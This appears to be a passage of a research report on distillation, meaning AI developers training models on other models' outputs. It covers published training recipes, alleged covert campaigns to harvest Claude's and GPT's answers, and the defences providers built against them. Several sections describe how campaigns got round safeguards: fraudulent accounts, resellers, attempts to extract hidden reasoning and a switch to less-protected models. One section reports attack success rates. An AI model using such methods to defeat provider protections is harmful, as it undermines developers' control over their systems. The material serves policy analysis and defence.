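DeepSeek-R1 showed in January 2025 that small models could improve greatly by learning from a stronger outside model. DeepSeek first trained the large R1 model to reason by reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model,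 which scored 47.0 per cent on the same problems, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent. Learning from R1 took less compute and produced better results, which gave developers of small models a strong reason to use this method.

These results concern skill. The six students kept the pretraining of their original developers and did not become copies of R1 in other respects. But after this training, models from two rival families shared reasoning habits that came from a third company.

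*Nemotron 3 Ultra* contains one of the most detailed public lists of teacher models used in fine-tuning. NVIDIA used answers from models by five other developers and assigned different models to different tasks.

| Task | Teacher | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 3.5 million solutions |
| Mathematics, excluding proofs | DeepSeek-V3.2 and a specialised version of it | 3.7 million solutions |
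| Working at a computer's command line | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 370,000 conversations |
| Fixing faults in software | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder | Not stated |
| Searching the web | MiniMax 2.1, MiniMax 2.5, GLM 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B | About 21,700 searches from GPT-OSS-120B |
| Conversation | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Not stated |

GLM-5 wrote all the candidate replies in the chat data that NVIDIA describes. It also wrote the user's messages, following strategies that people had written, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. An NVIDIA model then picked the best reply. The student therefore had effectively one teacher for conversation, however many other models taught it to program. This means that the teachers' conversational habits could not average out. Whether a habit of GLM-5's survived depends on which replies the NVIDIA model favored and on the later training.

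The model that scores a student's answers may itself be built on another developer's model. For the slightly older *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA scored answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback with a model it released as Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM. The name suggests that NVIDIA built it on a Qwen3 model. A student that learned from its scores could then pick up some of Qwen3's judgement without training on any text that Qwen3 generated.

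NVIDIA also filtered the teachers' outputs. For software repair, it discarded attempts in which the teacher kept undoing its own edits, read files at length without changing anything, or never tested its fix. For graphics chip programs, it checked that the results were correct and kept the best-performing programs. Such filters give the student more competent work to train on than its teachers' average, but these checks would not remove unnecessary compliments to the user.

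Judging by the number and length of the training sequences, all this fine-tuning covered at most about 70 billion tokens, or 0.35 per cent of the pretraining total. GLM-5 would therefore barely show up in a count of all training tokens.

### Teachers that arrive with somebody else's data

A developer who downloads a finished dataset can end up training on the outputs of models that someone else chose. About 70 per cent of the 12.5-trillion-token corpus behind *Motif 3* (2026) is human and synthetic data that NVIDIA had released. The Italian model in *EngGPT2* (2026), which its makers describe as "sovereign", was trained on an NVIDIA collection of questions and solutions written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. The collection's licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained on it to follow the terms of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

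A widely used dataset could concentrate influence more than any single developer's choice does. If ten companies train on NVIDIA's release, their models all learn from the same teacher models, even if none of the companies compared Qwen3 with an alternative. But a released dataset stays the same after better models replace its teachers, so new models still train on the old teachers' outputs. This weakens the link between a model's current success and its influence.

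One model can also influence another through a model trained in between. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining, NVIDIA had a Qwen3 model write out the reasoning for multiple-choice questions about moral situations. The questions were built from two collections of human-written situations, norms and actions. Nemotron 3.5 Super was then trained to match the resulting base model's probabilities, so some of Qwen3's moral reasoning may have reached it through Ultra. Nobody has measured how much did, but experiments with documents about AI behaviour suggest that a small amount of such material in pretraining can have a large effect on a model's conduct.

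### Reinforcement learning and in-house specialists

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers needs no teacher model. The student tries to solve a mathematics problem or repair a program, and a script checks the result. In Nemotron 3 Ultra's training for software repair, the model received a reward of one if its repair passed hidden tests and zero otherwise. No other model's preferences affected the reward, so the model could be rewarded for a method that no teacher had ever used.

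The check is also narrow. A pass or fail gives at most one bit about an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Tests of a program do not depend on how the model explains its work, so any change in tone during this training is a side effect. The student has to produce successful attempts before it can learn from them, and its earlier fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions affects what it tries. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks therefore limits the teacher's influence on how well the student reasons more than on how the student treats people.

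For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use a model to judge attempts. When training V4, DeepSeek removed the separate scoring model and had V4 grade its own attempts using written rubrics. DeepSeek reports that this required few human annotations. A model that grades its own work could reinforce its existing preferences, although the rubrics and annotations give people some control.

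The newest recipes use teacher models again in the final stage. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning for each. It then replaced the old mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which more than ten of these specialists taught a single student. The loss is a weighted sum of the student's divergence from each teacher, and DeepSeek set the weights according to each teacher's importance. DeepSeek compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, rather than only for the token the student had produced, because this made training more stable.

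NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in the same way, with more than ten teachers and in two rounds. After the first round, it trained new specialists from the improved student and used them, along with some of the earlier teachers, for the second. Xiaomi used a similar method for MiMo-V2-Flash. Alibaba had already trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the output probabilities of two larger ones in 2025, using about a tenth as much computation as reinforcement learning.

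These specialists pass on what they learned from checkable tasks to the student, but they are closely related to it. *MOPD* (2026) tested whether that matters, using a Qwen3 student with 30 billion parameters. Training went smoothly with teachers that had started from the same model as the student. When a stronger Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters replaced the mathematics teacher, training became steadily less stable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps. The test covered only one student and one subject, but it gives developers a technical reason to use their own specialists for this method and to take only finished text from outside models.

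The close relationship between teacher and student affects the bypass argument in two opposite ways. When they share starting weights, traits can pass between them through unrelated data, so this stage might transmit habits that no filter would detect. But a specialist that recently branched off from the student has had little time to develop different habits, and its most distinctive features should come from its special training. In the experiments with related teachers, the teacher and student already differed little at the start. Both DeepSeek and NVIDIA also picked these teachers by subject, so no outside model's market success directly affected the choice.

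### The recipes side by side

The table lists one or more stages for each model. "Probabilities" means that the student learned to match a teacher's predictions.

| Model | Date of report | Stage | Model-made data | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | Alignment | Over 98% | Mixtral 8x7B, then earlier versions of itself |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Fine-tuning | Over 2.7 million coding examples, among others | Mainly itself |
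| Phi-4 | December 2024 | Pretraining | 40% newly written, 15% rewritten | GPT-4 |
| DeepSeek-R1's students | January 2025 | Fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Pretraining | Probabilities | Unnamed |
| Qwen3, smaller models | May 2025 | Post-training | Answers and probabilities | Two larger Qwen3 models |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Pretraining | Rewritten texts on general knowledge and mathematics | Unnamed |
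| Ministral 3 | January 2026 | Pretraining | Probabilities | Mistral Small 3.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | End of post-training | Scores for the student's own attempts | In-house specialists |
| Trinity Large, from Sirovatka and colleagues | February 2026 | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Over 8 trillion tokens generated; 17 trillion used in pretraining | For fine-tuning, unnamed "stronger teacher models" |
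| *DeepSeek-V4* | 2026 | End of post-training | Probabilities for the student's own attempts | More than ten in-house specialists |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | June 2026 | Pretraining | Rewritten pages, questions, legal and moral texts | Qwen3 models for several of the new sets |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | June 2026 | Fine-tuning | Millions of answers | Models from five other developers |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | June 2026 | End of post-training | Scores for the student's own attempts | More than ten in-house specialists |
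| *Motif 3* | August 2026 | Pretraining | About 70% from NVIDIA's mixed human and synthetic data | The teachers behind NVIDIA's data |
| Baguettotron, from *It's All Training* | September 2026 | All training | Entire corpus of almost 80 billion tokens | Several, including a Gemma 3 model and an unnamed leading model |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, from *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | October 2026 | Continued pretraining | Probabilities over 1 trillion tokens | Nemotron 3 Super |
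| Nemotron 3.5 Super, from *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | October 2026 | Continued pretraining | Probabilities over 1 trillion tokens | Nemotron 3 Ultra |

Each developer counts something different, so the rows can't show whether the synthetic share is growing. They do show that model-made data are now common in every stage of training, as the first premise of the bypass argument requires. Outside models mostly supply finished text, especially for fine-tuning, while probabilities and token-by-token scores usually come from a model in the same company. A popular rival is therefore most likely to influence a student model through the answers it writes.

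### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The companies behind the most widely used models publish far less. Anthropic has been the most explicit about one kind of synthetic data. In 2022 it introduced *Constitutional AI*, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. The model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices guide reinforcement learning. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and said that Claude uses it to construct several types of training data, including conversations in which the constitution matters, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers.

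People at Anthropic are responsible for the constitution, so human judgement enters every generation through it, though Anthropic has also asked existing Claude models to comment on it. But the constitution leaves many cases open. If it asks for honesty and kindness, an earlier Claude has to decide how to tell a user that a novel is dull, and a later Claude learns from thousands of such decisions. Anthropic does not state how much of the training data is produced this way or which version of Claude wrote it, and both are needed to estimate the old model's influence on the new one.

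OpenAI described a related method, *deliberative alignment*, in December 2024. A model that can see OpenAI's written safety rules produces answers that include reasoning about those rules, another model grades the answers, and the student learns to reason the same way without seeing the rules. The method needs no human-written answers. In its February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI said it had developed ways to train larger models on data derived from smaller models, which it did not name. So the teacher need not be the strongest model available if the purpose is to pass on behaviour rather than skill.

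Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) confirms that the smaller Gemini 2.5 models learned from a larger teacher model's probabilities. Google stored only the most important probabilities at each position and, as with Gemma 3, did not name the teacher. None of these disclosures includes the overall share of synthetic data in a flagship model's training.

Even open recipes leave some models unnamed. Sirovatka and colleagues do not identify their "stronger teacher models", and PleIAs does not identify its leading one. NVIDIA names many other models but says only that "a strong model" produced the sample work used to train its specialist for office tasks. A developer might omit a name because of licence terms, because it used a rival's outputs without permission, or for other reasons, and the omission alone does not show which applies.

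Even a full list of teachers would not prove the second premise, because developers test synthetic data mainly for the skill they want. NVIDIA found that its legal data raised a small model's average on legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7, and that its fact questions raised another score from 40.2 to 50.2. Those experiments compare training with and without the data, so they don't show how the choice of teacher affects the student. Comparing teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra would mean replacing GLM-5's conversations with another model's, repeating the rest of post-training, and checking whether the two students treat users differently.

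## Reports by companies and governments: training on rivals' outputs

A developer is unlikely to name a teacher model in its published recipe if it had no permission to use it. But companies that sell access to leading models have records of which accounts send requests and what those requests contain. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used these records to accuse Chinese developers of secretly training on their models' outputs, and the US government made similar accusations. If the accusations are true, some companies have used leading rival models as teachers on a much larger scale than the published recipes show.

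### The first accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and the model's answer, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the three companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

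All three companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, the kind of grading used in reinforcement learning, and write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. If DeepSeek trained on those replies, as Anthropic thinks likely, its model would have learned an attitude that DeepSeek chose, expressed in Claude's wording.

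Anthropic called distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but objected to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

The White House took up the issue in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that such copying can also remove a model's guardrails. China's embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought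 it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had trained on his company's outputs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

Anthropic had meanwhile accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of running the largest campaign against Claude so far.

### Anthropic's September count

In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives daily averages.

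| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

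DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times the total Anthropic gave in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's hidden reasoning on software and other long tasks and used the transcripts to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic names the fine-tuned models, which makes this claim more specific than those made in February. But it does not say how many of the 151 million exchanges went into each model, or how much other data Alibaba used.

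Moonshot allegedly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used outside coding tools. If so, some people who judged Kimi or DeepSeek by its answers were judging Claude's answers, and a researcher who tested either model through its maker's own service could have found a resemblance to Claude that didn't come from training.

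Other companies obtained the data indirectly. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had logged them through intermediary services. Anthropic believes that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reselling service and collect conversations with American models. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A market in transcripts could give popular models more influence even if buyers never compare models, because a model with more users produces more conversations to sell.

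The totals do not equal the number of new training examples. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning transcripts it had already collected. Zhipu and Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers. Xiaomi sent conversations between its own models and their users to Claude, and sometimes had Claude write both the user's request and the reply.

### The US agencies' advisory

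On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it.

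According to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. The agencies also say StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model. Besides programming and mathematics, the skills involved include creative writing and assistant behaviour for DeepSeek and customer-service dialogue for Alibaba, so the student models might also have learned some of their manner towards users from their teachers.

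However, the agencies published no records that outsiders could use to check the lists, and some entries are puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek used American models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But their list of teachers includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but could not have used it for the original R1. Moonshot's list includes GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from the same family as one that NVIDIA used openly for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so not every entry records secret access to a closed model.

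The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

### China's response and the Reuters review

According to The Next Web, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

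Chinese officials apparently defended the method in private as well as denying the charge. A US official told Reuters that, at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

This account comes from a Reuters investigation, which The Straits Times published in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents came from the people who used the American models or encouraged distillation, so they do not depend on what American companies chose to disclose.

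In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents.

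The documents confirm that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, and that some see no need to hide it. They do not confirm the covert campaigns. Reuters gives a size for only one project, which used about one example for every 14,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

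Reuters' sources also disagreed about how much distillation matters, and none of them offered a measurement. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### OpenAI's reports and the GPT-6 Astra allegation

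OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether one organisation was behind all the requests. Activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI later connected a network of over 15,000 users to the campaign, which it said it had stopped by 28 July. It described the requests as attempts that had not necessarily succeeded. It said the operators did obtain some hidden reasoning in readable form, but it published no success rate.

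In October, The Information, a technology news site, made a more serious claim about training. *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* cites people with direct knowledge who said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, to train DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The allegation remains unconfirmed. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, none of the three companies had confirmed it, and nobody had published server logs, account records or training data to support it. OKdiario reported that on 20 November OpenAI attributed some of the year's distillation attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. That makes the allegation somewhat more plausible, but an attempt to copy a model is not evidence that the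 results were used in a particular product.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and DeepSeek launched its upgraded model on 17 October, about six weeks later. That is enough time to collect Astra's answers and fine-tune a model on them, but very little time to make Astra's text a large part of a new pretraining run. If the report is right, Astra therefore most likely influenced these models in post-training.

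### Estimating the amount of text

Anthropic counted exchanges but gave no average length, so the amount of text can only be estimated. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would contain about 0.3 trillion tokens. That is 1 per cent of a 30-trillion-token pretraining corpus, an assumed size close to the 32 trillion that DeepSeek reported for V4. The number of exchanges is about 190 times the 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's students.

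The exchanges may have been much longer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI. He estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. CNAS also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that R1's fine-tuning data contained 6.4 billion tokens. The table applies these figures to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges.

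| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of a 30-trillion-token corpus | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 trillion | 1% | 47 |
| 9,400 | 1.4 trillion | 5% | 220 |
| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | 13% | 590 |

Exchanges in long software tasks are lengthy partly because each new request usually includes the conversation so far. Much of the text in the higher estimates could therefore be repetition or material that Claude did not write.

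The transcripts are better compared with fine-tuning data than with pretraining data, because Anthropic says Alibaba used them for fine-tuning. NVIDIA's fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3 Ultra was at most about 70 billion tokens. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, less than a quarter of Alibaba's would contain that much text. The transcripts could therefore supply all the data for a fine-tuning stage, even though they would be a very small share of a pretraining corpus.

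Alibaba may also have discarded most of Claude's text. NVIDIA used at most 0.4 per cent of the translations it generated for the larger Nemotron 3.5 model. If Alibaba kept the same proportion, about 600,000 exchanges would remain, fewer than the examples used to train R1's student models. If Anthropic detected all the exchanges, their number sets an upper limit on how much of Claude's text Alibaba gathered through these accounts in those three months, but almost no lower limit on how much entered training.

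### From requests to trained models

A provider's records are good evidence of attempts, volume and targets. Anthropic says it identified the companies in its February report through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check this, but Anthropic would gain little by inventing the total of 151 million exchanges, because it sells secure access to its model and the figure shows how much its defences failed to prevent.

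The records are also incomplete. CNAS points out that customers can reach the same model through several cloud companies, which often promise to keep requests private from the model's developer. For example, Anthropic may not see anything a company sends to Claude through Amazon's service.

A provider usually cannot see what happens to its model's answers afterwards. The SenseTime case may be an exception. The company reportedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could have seen evidence of training in the conversations. However, Anthropic does not report the amount of data or its effect on the finished model.

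To measure how much the copied data improved the student, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the data and once without. CNAS explains that they would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the copied data, none of which they can access, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Estimating w would take a third run, with a second teacher.

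Test scores do not settle the question either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern because those skills may be easier to copy, but the companies could also have chosen to use scarce computing power on skills that customers pay for. CNAS still concludes that distillation must be worthwhile, since capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if they invested so much in something that did not work. This is a reasonable argument that the companies expected to gain skill, but it doesn't show whether their models also became more like Claude in how much they flatter or how readily they refuse.

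The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of copying their models, and those companies often charge less. Anthropic also supports American restrictions on chip exports to China, and used its February report to argue that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copied capabilities and so does not prove that the restrictions have failed. The US government can use the same explanation to support sanctions. These interests give more reason to doubt the claims about how much the copying achieved than to doubt the counts of requests. Chinese companies and officials, in turn, have an incentive to play down a practice that could expose them to penalties.

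### Whether blocking works

Selection would matter much less if companies could reliably keep rivals from training on a successful model, but banning accounts has not been enough. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. In written evidence to the Senate in April, Toner (2026) wrote that American companies had had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse of their models, and that stricter controls also make the products harder for ordinary customers to use.

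Later measures may have worked better. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic, the number of extracted reasoning tokens also fell by a factor of 10 to 100. That is the same proportional reduction, so these may be the same result. Anthropic said the new filters could block some harmless requests, but fewer than 0.1 per cent of them.

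If the cut had applied to Alibaba's entire campaign, between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges would have remained, or roughly 2 to 19 times the number of examples used to train the models distilled from R1. Such a reduction would make copying slower and more expensive, but a company could still collect enough exchanges for fine-tuning.

OpenAI reported even larger reductions on 20 November, but in its own simulated attacks. Attempts to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against the new GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. To recover the same amount, an attacker would need about 270 times as many attempts in the first case and 25 times as many in the second. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI was taking action against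 thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

These tests concern only hidden reasoning. Customers must still be able to read the model's final answers, which contain most of what a student model could learn about its teacher's manner. Protecting the reasoning might therefore reduce how much skill the student gains while leaving the teacher's tone, flattery and preferences almost as easy to copy.

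Some countermeasures would also affect manner. The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), this could mean varying the responses, adding stylistic inconsistencies or passing the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. A student trained on such answers would learn from a distorted version of its teacher's behavior, which should lower w, especially for style. The Next Web objects that providers would be acting on suspicion, so an honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

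Blocking can also change which model becomes the teacher. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Sources cited by IBTimes UK also said that Anthropic's tighter defences had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI. In such cases, the most influential model is the best one that a rival can still reach. Selection would then favour weak protection as well as high performance, and the less protected model's traits would spread even though the protection is a property of the service, not the model.

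*Countering Model Distillation* (2026), by the American policy research institute RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models considerably worse. It suggests that broader policy tools might be needed. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has built the gains into its own model, others can learn freely from that model. Banning the first company's accounts later would not stop them.

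## Usage and selection data: whether successful models become the teachers

The bypass argument requires companies to choose teacher models because of their success. The best-selling model may not top the benchmark rankings, and neither the best seller nor the top scorer is necessarily cheap to run, legal to copy or easy to access. Choosing a teacher by sales would spread different traits from choosing one by licence.

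### A switch within 24 hours

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude in early 2026, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so at least one developer was following new releases closely enough to change teachers quickly.

A model that has been on sale for less than a day has hardly any customers, so MiniMax must have relied on Anthropic's reputation, the test scores published at launch or its own quick trials. The switch is therefore evidence that developers follow expected capability rather than popularity. Switching was also easy if MiniMax could use its existing accounts to reach the new model. Both teachers were Anthropic models, and if MiniMax trained on equal amounts of text from each, its average teacher moved by half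 the difference between two successive Claude models. That difference could be considerable for long coding tasks but slight for manner.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article on the same campaigns, argues that Claude had become a much more valuable teacher than its earlier versions because it was now so good at carrying out long tasks with tools, which would mean that this one skill attracted the copiers.

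### Descendants on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models and datasets. Someone who uploads a modified model can record which model it started from, so researchers can count each model's *derivatives*. These counts measure how often developers reuse a model's weights, not how often they train other models on its outputs.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1 per cent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's Llama family peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent. With the top two families at 69 and 11 per cent, the effective number of parent families is about two, however the remaining 20 per cent is divided.

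Counts of derivative models depend on how a derivative is defined. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448 derivatives for Qwen, 4.7 times Llama's total, and 82,506 for Google's models. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000. Part of the gap may come from counting every model tagged Qwen. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* found that by mid-2025 about 113,000 models used Qwen as their base, while over 200,000 carried a Qwen tag.

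Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who use open models take the best one by default. That would make selection strong. But Qwen also comes in many sizes, including very small ones. In February 2026, people downloaded six small Qwen3 models about as often as all the models of six competing organisations combined. DeepSeek publishes mainly very large models, which few people can afford to fine-tune. In January 2026 it had the largest share of open-model use on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, but in mid-2025 it had only about 6,000 derivatives.

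Neither downloads nor OpenRouter traffic is a very good measure of success. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, point out that OpenRouter has a limited range of users and favours models not available through other services, while automatic software inflates download counts. They counted at most one download per user per day and considered only models less than a year old. By that measure, DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025 and Qwen had 4.6 per cent. Neither share includes downloads of other people's adaptations of these models.

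The largest study of descent among models is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which covers 1.86 million models of every kind. The most downloaded model, a detector of explicit images, was not the one with the most direct descendants, which was an image generator. One family tree starts from an IBM language model with 18 direct descendants. Thirteen of these are *quantisations*, compressed copies that involve little or no new learning, and only two of the 18 have descendants of their own. The effects of selection need long chains of descent to accumulate, but most derivatives have no descendants.

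Laufer and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Fine-tuners change models quickly and in the same directions, for example from many languages towards English only. The study compared models' published descriptions, which list details such as licence, language and task, so it does not cover how models behave towards users. If behaviour followed the same pattern, what developers routinely do to a model after adopting it would matter more than which model they adopted.

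### The teachers named in public datasets

Hugging Face also hosts datasets of model outputs, whose titles often name a teacher. In one archived copy of its list of trending datasets, three of the top four had titles referring to Claude Fable 5. *Huge Code Datasets*, a collection by the user Knixee, includes a set of 18.5 million rows named after models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Fable 5 and Qwen 3.7 Max. Nearly all the models named are leading commercial ones, as the bypass argument would predict. However, a title is weak evidence of where the data came from, and a trending list reflects what interests people that week more than what they train on.

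The small group TeichAI combined the two kinds of descent in one model. It published about 1,000 reasoning examples named after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, along with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose title presents it as a student of Gemini 3 Pro. The weights came from Qwen because they were open and small, and the reasoning came from Google's model, presumably because it was good.

The outputs of old teacher models also remain in use long after better teachers appear. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built for Tamil, lists among its training data a translation of Alpaca, a dataset whose answers were generated in early 2023 by an OpenAI model that people had long since stopped using. *Model Maps* (2026), a study of how models depend on earlier ones, found that many of the sources behind the training data it traced came from OpenAI, and that the same sources were used in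 several later datasets, so a student model may be trained on them more than once.

Some models become teachers by accident. *Model Maps* reports that Anthropic noticed Claude 4 repeating false statements that Claude 3 had made up, and traced them to Claude 3 text that Anthropic had unintentionally collected from the web. Claude 3 influenced its successor because its text was online, without anyone choosing it as a teacher.

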